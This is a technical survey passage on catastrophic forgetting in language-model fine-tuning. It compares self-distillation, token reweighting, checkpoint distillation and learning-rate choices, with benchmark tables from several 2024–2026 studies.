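Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks have only demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for these tasks. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDFT both are versions of the same model, but only the teacher has the demonstration in its prompt. The method relies on language models being able to follow an example in the prompt without changing their weights.

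For a prompt x with demonstration c, training goes as follows:

1. The student receives x alone and writes a response y.
2. The teacher receives x and c, with an instruction to answer in its own way. It then goes through the student's response and assigns probabilities to the next token at each position.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities at each position move closer to the teacher's.
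4. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's, so that the teacher benefits from what the student has learned.

The objective is

loss = D(student given x ‖ teacher given x and c),

which the algorithm breaks down into one term per token. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two distributions in the opposite order.

Suppose the student's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the teacher, which has the demonstration in its prompt, gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). With the teacher first in the KL divergence, the gradient is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). If the demonstration contained the second token at this point, ordinary SFT would give (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The self-distillation gradient is smaller, and it also raises the logit of the third token, which has a probability of 0.2 under the teacher and 0.1 under the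 student.

A good teacher has to be correct while staying close to the original model. In the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The researchers read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model was not merely copying the answer. The teacher, which is the model with the demonstration in its prompt, was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

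The table gives accuracy on each new task, followed by the average over six earlier tests.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Science: new / earlier | Tool use: new / earlier | Medicine: new / earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

As in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, instruction following suffered most. After SFT on science, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, which accounts for more than half of the average loss. SDFT kept it at 66.8. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, so gentler settings might have reduced SFT's losses while also lowering that accuracy.

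SDFT also taught the model new facts. The researchers generated questions from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. SFT on the questions and answers reached 80% strict accuracy, and SDFT reached 89%. On questions that drew on the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and SDFT 98%. In another experiment, Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was trained on medical answers that didn't include reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT shortened them only slightly and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

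To test whether the teacher alone explained the gains, the researchers also trained the student on responses that the teacher had written in advance. On tool use, this worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT, so it mattered that SDFT trains the student on its own text.

These benefits depend on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On the science task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it led by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though the student has no text to refer to. The method worked poorly for larger changes in behaviour, such as turning an ordinary chat model into one that writes out its reasoning.

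### Self-distillation that forgot more than reinforcement learning

A related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), shows the teacher either feedback on the student's attempts or a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports that it learned more and forgot less than GRPO. After training on one set of programming problems, SDPO solved 48.8% of them, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and averaged 42.4 on other tests, compared with 41.8.

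In *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite over a longer sequence. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO with a fixed teacher first raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. When the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

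Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that the student's own text determines where the corrections fall, but the teacher determines what they are. A teacher with one solution in its prompt may favour that solution's wording or layout even when many others would be just as good. This is a milder form of the problem with the annotator who always used the second token. The researchers prove that a teacher's target moves the model further than necessary unless it is the nearest distribution with the same success rate. SDPO also makes a correction at every token, so it trains the model on any quirk in the teacher's preferences many times, and a teacher that follows the student too quickly reinforces the quirk.

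The first remedy was to update the teacher every ten steps instead of making continuous 5% updates, which raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3 to 71.8. The second kept only the 16 largest components of the change in each weight matrix and halved them. After mathematics training, this raised the logic puzzle score from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, but lowered the competition mathematics score from 56.4% to 50.2%.

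Wang and colleagues did not test SDFT, so these results do not directly contradict those for SDFT, which had also learned three tasks in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. But SDFT's teacher works in the same way, and Shenfeld and colleagues too found that training became unstable when the teacher was the current student. On-policy text seems to reduce forgetting only when what the model learns from it is also close to the model's own behaviour.

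### Down-weighting conflicts and leaving out unknown facts

Generating text during training is expensive, so some researchers keep ordinary demonstrations and reduce the influence of the tokens that do most damage. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, identify these as "confident conflicts", where the model strongly expects one token and the demonstration has another. Their illustration is a model that would call an object a "ball" and has to learn "truncated icosahedron". A low probability alone doesn't reveal a conflict, because the model may simply be unsure and have spread its probability over many tokens. Entropy distinguishes the two cases:

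H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. In a first experiment, Diao and colleagues excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests but also discarded material the model needed to learn. Their main method therefore multiplies each token's loss by a weight between 0 and 1:

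loss = −Σₜ (Hₜ / log 20) log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The method calculates Hₜ from the 20 most probable tokens, so its maximum is log 20. For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), H is 0.80 and the weight is 0.27. For a more confident model with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), H is 0.11 and the weight is 0.04. If the demonstration contains the third token, ordinary SFT makes a large update in both cases, while this method makes almost none in the second.

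They tested the method on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a large Qwen3 model. The general tests were MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to.

| Model | Mathematics: before / SFT / entropy-adaptive | General tests: before / SFT / entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
| GLM4 9B | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |
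| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |

The method retained more than SFT on all three models and lost at most one point in mathematics. Some forgetting remained, and the averages don't show all of it. The 32-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 84.1 to 79.0, but a gain on the pronoun test partly offset this drop in the average. The weighting also treats all confident expectations alike, whether correct or mistaken, so it would slow learning from a demonstration meant to correct a confident error.

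Developers can also remove harmful demonstrations before training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues studied what happens when demonstrations contain facts the model lacks. They questioned Google's PaLM 2-M repeatedly with different example prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. The increase in wrong answers was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

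One interpretation is that such demonstrations teach the model to state things its own knowledge does not support. The simplest precautions are to leave out answers the model cannot produce, or to stop training before it has memorised them. However, the model did better when the training data included facts it recalled only some of the time than when the data was limited to facts it already knew perfectly. The results on the disaster questions suggest that how a model learns new facts also matters, although Shenfeld and colleagues did not check whether SDFT avoids the false answers that Gekhman and colleagues observed.

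### Restoring abilities from an earlier checkpoint

On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that an earlier training stage damaged. The developer uses a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before that stage as the teacher. The current model writes responses to general prompts, and training moves its probabilities toward the checkpoint's at each token. The teacher needs no demonstration because it still has those abilities.

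Thinking Machines tried this in 2025 with Qwen3-8B, which it had trained on a company's internal documents. That training lowered the model's IFEval score from 85 to 79, even though the data also included ordinary chat. Distillation from the original model then raised the score to 83 without erasing what the model had learned from the documents.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested the same procedure after their SFT runs, where there was more damage to repair. It left accuracy on the new tasks almost unchanged and recovered 81% of the average loss after tool-use training, 56% after science and 45% after medicine. After science training, it raised IFEval from 35.3 to 52.9, well short of the original 74.3. SDFT, which avoided most of the damage, retained more of the original performance in all three cases.

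Developers of much larger models now build such a step into their training. Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in 2026, with SFT and several stages of reinforcement learning, and used checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers to recover skills that later stages had weakened. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA chose the strongest intermediate checkpoint in each subject as the teacher for that subject. It also used on-policy distillation to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Many of the stages in these recipes are reinforcement learning, which is also on-policy, so the developers evidently do not expect on-policy training alone to preserve what a model has already learned.

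## The case for smaller learning rates

Unlike freezing, penalties, replay and on-policy text, the fifth proposal adds nothing to ordinary SFT and only lowers the learning rate. It rests on the view that SFT causes forgetting mainly because its steps are too large for a pretrained model, and that the same demonstrations would do little harm at a lower rate. Some results had already suggested this. For example, when Zhu and colleagues cut the rate to a quarter, the model kept most of the instruction-following ability that it lost at the higher rate.

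### Medical calculations at two learning rates

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested the idea on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 training questions that require calculating a value, such as a clinical risk score, from a patient's notes. The demonstrations included worked reasoning. The researchers measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, HumanEval and a test of grade-school mathematics, and kept the checkpoint with the best medical accuracy from each run. The table compares learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁶.

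| Model | Medical accuracy, higher rate | Medical accuracy, lower rate | General score, higher rate | General score, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.6% | 49.5% | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.8% | 54.8% | 54.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.1% | 55.9% | 26.6 | 67.3 |

On average, the lower rate gave medical accuracy 2.4 points lower and general ability 31 points higher. Lin and colleagues call the medical results comparable, which is fair for Gemma but generous for Qwen2.5, which lost five points. The lower rate didn't prevent all forgetting. When the researchers averaged Gemma's original and fine-tuned weights, the resulting model scored 76.4 on the general tests, so Gemma had probably lost several points even at the lower rate.

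Still, lowering the rate preserved general ability better than any remedy tried at the higher rate that didn't sacrifice most of the medical gains. A penalty on distance from the starting weights raised the average general score only from 38.1 to 39.5. TALR, the researchers' own method, raised it to 50.2, well below the 69.2 that plain SFT achieved at the lower rate. TALR multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the model's probability for the token and τ is the median token loss in the batch. With τ = 1, a token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1. Unlike Diao and colleagues' entropy weighting, this also reduces the influence of tokens the model is merely unsure about. LoRA barely learned the task at either rate, but this wasn't a fair test because LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning.

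Lin and colleagues also derived a bound on forgetting. If training lowers the loss on the new data by Δ, then under their assumptions

rise in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the effective size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first remains however small the steps are, so the bound is consistent with forgetting that no learning rate can prevent. A second result says that the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example. Demonstrations with four times as many such tokens would need steps half as large. This may explain an exception in the experiments. When the models learned to match shopping searches to products from the correct label alone, without any reasoning to imitate, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one.

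The lower rate can also reduce performance on the new task much more. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods on Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. After ordinary SFT, Qwen3-4B won 89.0% of comparisons with the original model (adjusted for ties) but lost an average of 14.3 points on four general tests. A small learning rate cut that loss to 0.7 points, but the win rate fell to 77.5%. Since an unchanged model would score 50%, the small rate gave up nearly a third of the improvement. DFT, a method that reweights tokens, did better than the small rate on both measures, with a win rate of 80.0% and a 2.4-point gain on the general tests.

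### Better base models that fine-tune worse

Whether a learning rate is too high also depends on the pretrained model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant conversations. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, the final checkpoint did no better after fine-tuning than the one from halfway through pretraining, at 1.5 trillion tokens.

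Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". A poorly chosen learning rate does not fully explain it, because the AlpacaEval score still fell when they tuned the rate for each checkpoint to perform best on the new task. The effect also varied with the task and the model. When they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, although some of its older abilities suffered. They did not find overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far fewer tokens per parameter than in OLMo-1B's pretraining.

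To study the cause of overtraining, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, the gains from pretraining outweighed this damage, but beyond a certain number of tokens the noisy model got worse as pretraining continued. With more noise, this decline began after fewer tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, with the decline starting earlier at higher rates. A lower rate can therefore postpone overtraining, but they caution that it can also prevent the model from learning the new task.

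### Why a larger step adds more drift than it removes loss

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion fine-tuned OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH at several constant learning rates. At any given SFT training loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. The benefit of lower rates therefore can't be explained just by the model learning less, as measured by training loss.

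They then measured how far each model's internal representations had moved. For a set of texts, they recorded the features at a given layer before and after fine-tuning and found the k directions along which the features varied most. These directions span a subspace, and the mean principal angle measures how far that subspace has turned:

angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos(σᵢ)

Here σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of dot products between the old directions and the new ones. With one direction, this is the ordinary angle between two lines. The angle is zero if the subspace has not moved and π/2 if the old and new subspaces are perpendicular. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. Much of the rotation occurred in the first steps of fine-tuning.

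To explain this, Rofin and colleagues examined what happens along a single training step. As the step gets longer, the angle grows roughly in proportion to its length, but each extra unit of length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length s lowers the loss by 10s − 2s² units and adds s units of drift. A step of length 1 lowers the loss by 8 units and a step of length 2 lowers it by 12, so doubling the step doubles the drift but lowers the loss by only 50% more. If every step behaves this way and none undoes another's drift, lowering the loss by 24 units takes either three short steps, which add 3 units of drift, or two long steps, which add 4.

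A large learning rate does much more damage when the loss has high curvature, because the s² term comes from that curvature. If the curvature doubles, the formula becomes 10s − 4s². A step of length 1 then removes 6 units, while a step of length 2 removes only 4 because it overshoots the lowest point. Removing 24 units now takes 4 units of drift with short steps and 12 with long ones.

### How pretraining raises the curvature

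The researchers call the highest curvature of the loss in any direction its sharpness. Formally, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. It limits the learning rate that training can tolerate. Along a direction with curvature h, a model at distance x from the lowest point has a gradient of hx, so one step at learning rate η takes it to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

At a learning rate η of 0.1, a gradient step with curvature h = 15 turns a displacement x from the minimum into −0.5x, so the model overshoots but still gets closer. A curvature of 25 turns it into −1.5x, and the model moves further away with every step. The limit is h = 2/η, which is 20 here. In many networks, sharpness (the largest curvature) rises during training until it reaches this limit and then fluctuates around it.

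Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which helps the model settle and reduces its loss. A lower rate also raises the limit on sharpness, so halving the rate to 0.05 would let sharpness rise to 40. If the developer then fine-tunes at a higher rate, the model starts in a region too sharp for steps of that size. Bethune and colleagues attributed part of the forgetting in their experiments to raising the rate again after pretraining.

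Rofin and colleagues could not compute sharpness directly for large models, so they estimated it by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. Sharpness grew during pretraining in all five models they examined. The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat and then rose steeply as the rate fell. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 at a fixed learning rate also caused much more forgetting, and rotated its representations further, when it started from checkpoints saved after the pretraining rate began to fall.

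The timing suggests that learning-rate decay increases sharpness, but a direct test did not confirm this. The researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness did not rise in either run and may have declined slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that the different pretraining data they used affected the result. Decay alone also does not easily explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, which all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero but were more fragile when trained on more tokens. The longer runs spent more steps at low rates, so decay could still have contributed. Limited capacity is a rival explanation, but by itself it does not explain why one model forgets different amounts at the same training loss.

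If sharpness is the cause, developers could also change pretraining to prevent some forgetting, for instance by shortening the period in which they lower the learning rate. For fine-tuning, Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that does not reduce performance on the new task. They can't identify that rate from their experiments, because they tracked the loss on the training demonstrations and not success on new examples.

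### When a lower rate did more harm

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a case in which a lower learning rate led to a larger drop in the IFEval score. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, using long reasoning demonstrations that a larger Qwen model had written and keeping only those with correct answers. The model scored 64.2% on IFEval before training. After one pass through the data, it scored 54.3% when trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 40.5% when trained at 1 × 10⁻⁵.

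Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to too little training. When they continued at the higher rate for eight passes, IFEval recovered to 68.9%, above its starting point. Scores on programming, science questions and open-ended requests also dipped and then recovered. Responses grew much longer at first, then shortened as the scores improved. In the long early responses, the model kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. It had apparently learned what long reasoning looks like before learning to use it. Such responses may reach the length limit before giving a final answer, so some of the early drop may reflect unfinished responses rather than a lost ability to follow instructions.

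On this account, the lower rate did worse because it left the model at an earlier and more disordered stage. One pass was only 80 training steps. If progress is measured crudely as learning rate multiplied by number of steps, the run at 1 × 10⁻⁵ would have needed about five passes to get as far as the other run did in one. The comparison therefore does not contradict the finding of Rofin and colleagues, who trained their models for long enough to compare them at the same loss. It does show that cutting the rate without adding steps can make forgetting look worse. Even the lower rate was twice the one that had badly damaged the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models of Lin and colleagues, although suitable rates vary with the model and the batch size.

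With the number of steps fixed at 640, eight passes through 2,500 examples in small batches gave an IFEval score of 63.4%, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 59.8%. Repetition seems to help a model absorb long reasoning, beyond the effect of taking more steps. However, sixteen passes at a constant rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics, and responses grew longer again. Long responses and falling scores can therefore occur with too little training or too much, so a developer has to know which stage the model has reached before deciding whether to train for longer or to stop.

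Recovery also depended on the model and the demonstrations. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the same data. The table gives IFEval scores after eight passes through each of three sets of demonstrations for the same problems. The first two sets came from the larger Qwen model, with and without its reasoning. The third contained human-written solutions, usually short and of varying quality.

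| Base model | Before SFT | Long reasoning | Solution only | Human-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.8% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 37.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 51.1% | 46.9% | 52.6% | 39.1% |

The human-written solutions lowered every model's score by at least 11 points, and the scores recovered little or not at all as training continued. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, because many of the human solutions skipped steps. But the two kinds of solution also differ in style and in how closely they resemble what a Qwen model would write, so the comparison cannot show that quality is the cause.

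## Is the source of the demonstrations or the training setup to blame?

When SFT damages a model, supporters of on-policy training blame the demonstrations, because the model did not write them, while supporters of smaller learning rates blame the training settings. Most experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because their SFT and on-policy runs differ in both text and settings. The answer determines whether developers have to generate new text throughout training or only need to search for better settings.

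### Rerunning the experiments with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated experiments that had counted against SFT, changing only its learning rate and batch size. They began with the tool-use task on which self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) had done well. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the task from 41.2% to 67.4%, but the model's average on six earlier tests fell from 65.0 to 54.3. With a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, it reached 66.3%, which is one fewer correct answer on the 97-question test, and kept an average of 63.5. SDFT reached 67.4% on the task and averaged 64.4 on the earlier tests, so its lead in retention shrank from ten points to less than one.

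They then reran four of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, who had found heavy forgetting under SFT and almost none under the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Each cell shows the points gained on the new task, followed by the average points lost on other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Llama 3 model and new task | SFT, Chen and colleagues' settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
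|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

On MMLU, the larger model learned more at the gentler settings and showed no forgetting on average. GRPO still did better in other cases, most clearly when the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on MMLU. GRPO ran at only one setting per task, so a similar search over settings might have improved its results too.

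Chen and colleagues trained the model on responses it had written before training. When they lowered the learning rate, the model fell short of the target accuracy even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Joshi and colleagues used smaller batches, which gave the 8-billion-parameter model four to eight times as many steps per pass. That may be part of why they succeeded, though they also trained on different text.

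### Choosing settings by gain plus retention

Developers usually keep the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose adding the two changes that matter:

score = change in new-task accuracy + change in average accuracy on earlier abilities

For the second term they averaged nine categories: code, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and 42 combinations for SDFT, which has an extra setting for how quickly the teacher follows the student. The new tasks were science questions, tool use and the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. The table shows the highest-scoring runs, again as points gained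 and lost.

| Qwen2.5 model and new task | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| 7B, tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
| 14B, science | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| 14B, tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| 14B, bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

The methods are close on science and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam at both model sizes. Much of that difference comes from mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT. If a developer could accept a loss of no more than 3 points, SFT would gain 7.3 points on the bar exam, compared with 18.5 for SDFT.

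For both methods, selecting by new-task accuracy alone reduced earlier ability more than it improved the new task. SFT gained another 2.2 points on science but lost 7.1 points of earlier ability, while SDFT gained 0.1 points on the bar exam and lost 3.1 points of earlier ability.

The average also hides large changes. SFT's loss of 1.4 points on science includes a nine-point drop in instruction-following, partly offset by a gain of nearly six points in code. SDFT lost almost 16 points of instruction-following in the same comparison. When the 14-billion-parameter model learned the bar exam material, its jailbreak-resistance score fell from 32.8 to 15.2 with SFT and to 16.7 with SDFT. Because the average weights every category equally, gains elsewhere can offset a loss in safety, so a developer who cares most about safety would need different weights.

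There are other reasons for caution. Joshi and colleagues chose the tool-use settings on the same 97 questions they used to report the results, and many of the bar exam questions are rewordings of training examples. They also struggled to reproduce the amount of forgetting that earlier work reported for SFT, even when they selected only for performance on the new task, and they don't know why.

### What remains of the KL law

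Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a law that ties forgetting to KL divergence on the new task. Joshi and colleagues did not measure that divergence, so their results can't refute the law. Their gentler runs may have ended closer to the starting model, which would be consistent with it. The results do refute the idea that SFT must end far from the starting model, but Shenfeld and colleagues had claimed only that it can, and had already shown with oracle labels that it need not.

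The three-token example shows how both sides could be right. The model starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first two tokens are correct, and the annotator always uses the second. Suppose SFT moves the model halfway to the annotator's distribution, to (0.35, 0.60, 0.05). The model is now right 95% of the time and has moved 0.33 nats in KL divergence, with the starting model as the first argument. If SFT moves it nine-tenths of the way, to (0.07, 0.92, 0.01), it is right 99% of the time but has moved 1.54 nats. The last four points of accuracy more than quadruple the distance, and gentle settings avoid that extra movement by forgoing those points. A model that only shifts probability among its own answers can reach 99% at (0.77, 0.22, 0.01), a distance of 0.14 nats. On-policy training still reaches the closer solution at equal accuracy, but on an easy task the difference may be too small to cause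 visible forgetting.

The theoretical paper *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this reading. It describes a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. If training uses only new data, the SFT loss is lowest when the old behaviour has no weight. Unlimited training would end there, but two passes at a low learning rate stop well short of it. A language model can also behave differently on different prompts, so it need not give up its old behaviour everywhere.

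Shenfeld and colleagues' earlier results are harder to reconcile with the reruns. They found heavy forgetting on the same chemistry dataset, even though they too varied SFT's settings, with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128. Joshi and colleagues' best SFT run on science used settings within those ranges, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, yet it lost less than one point on average over the six categories closest to the earlier tests. The range of settings therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, but the source of the demonstrations might. GPT-4o wrote those in the earlier study, whereas Joshi and colleagues used the set released with SDFT.

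*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports more direct evidence that the source of the demonstrations matters. Training on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which the researchers attribute to the closer match between the two Qwen models. But Gemma had already been trained as an assistant, unlike the Qwen base model, so it also had more learned behaviour to forget. Diao and colleagues also found a cluster of their "confident conflicts" in ordinary demonstrations but not in text the model generated itself.

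### When a developer cannot test every ability

Choosing training settings for retention requires tests of the abilities at risk, and a general assistant has too many of these abilities to list. Joshi and colleagues found that a few tests may be enough. They used the science task to choose three categories: general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. On the other two tasks, these three led to the same settings as all nine, because most abilities declined together. They also describe a search that starts with the smallest batch and lowers the learning rate whenever the loss exceeds two points. The search tried 4 settings instead of 21 and found the best one on two tasks, but on the bar exam its chosen setting had a combined score 2.7 points below the best.

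An untested ability could still decline independently of the others, so Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs that don't require testing earlier abilities. They tracked the size of the weight changes and the training loss, but neither distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones. KL divergence on the new task is an obvious candidate because measuring it requires only new prompts and a copy of the starting model. Measuring it in these runs would test the law and, if the law held, give developers a usable warning sign.

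Until then, on-policy training offers some protection against forgetting. The gap between learning rates that caused mild forgetting and those that caused severe forgetting was wider for SDFT than for SFT, and when the rate was too high, SDFT usually did less damage. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much compute to train as SFT, somewhat less than the 2.5 times its developers reported. The extra compute may be worthwhile for a developer who can test only a few abilities, but testing is still necessary because SDFT also caused severe forgetting at the highest learning rates.

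### Changes in representations and attention heads

If on-policy training preserves more of what a model knows, it should change the model's internal representations less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score that is close to 1 when paragraphs the model represented similarly before training are still represented similarly afterwards. After training to about the same accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 for reinforcement learning and 0.56 for SFT. In a small network trained on digits, they also found that steps that changed the outputs more tended to push the weights further in a direction that harmed the old task. Large training steps and text unlike the model's own could therefore do damage in the same way.

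Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for the attention heads it uses to answer questions about chemistry. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that let one token draw on others. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as which molecule the question names. They replaced some heads' activity on one prompt with the same heads' activity on the other, and looked for a small set of heads for which this was enough to switch the answer.

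The search found 297 heads in the original model, just over half of the total, 265 after SFT and 296 after reinforcement learning. About 52% of the original heads remained in the set after SFT, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. A random choice of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original set, so the SFT figure is only slightly above chance. That small difference could mean that SFT reorganised the model almost completely, or that the search gives unstable results. The heads also concern the new subject, not the abilities the model was at risk of losing.

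Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the comparison shows the effect of reinforcement learning after SFT. The final model performed better on earlier tasks even though its outputs on them had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This is some evidence against the view that distance explains forgetting, but it doesn't test the law directly, because the law concerns distance on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied one model and report no search over learning rates, so their results don't show whether gentler SFT would have preserved more heads.

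### The same on-policy training with different teachers

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, used on-policy distillation throughout and changed only the teacher. They started with Qwen base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. From each base model they made one teacher with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, then distilled one of the teachers into a fresh copy of the base model. Each cell gives points gained in mathematics, then points lost on seven other tests.

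| Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Student of SFT teacher | Student of reinforcement-learning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8 / 4.5 | 6.5 / −0.2 | 2.2 / 2.7 | 6.2 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14.9 / 2.9 | 10.0 / −0.7 | 8.9 / 2.2 | 10.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.0 / 2.8 | 14.1 / −0.8 | 13.0 / 4.1 | 14.2 / −0.8 |

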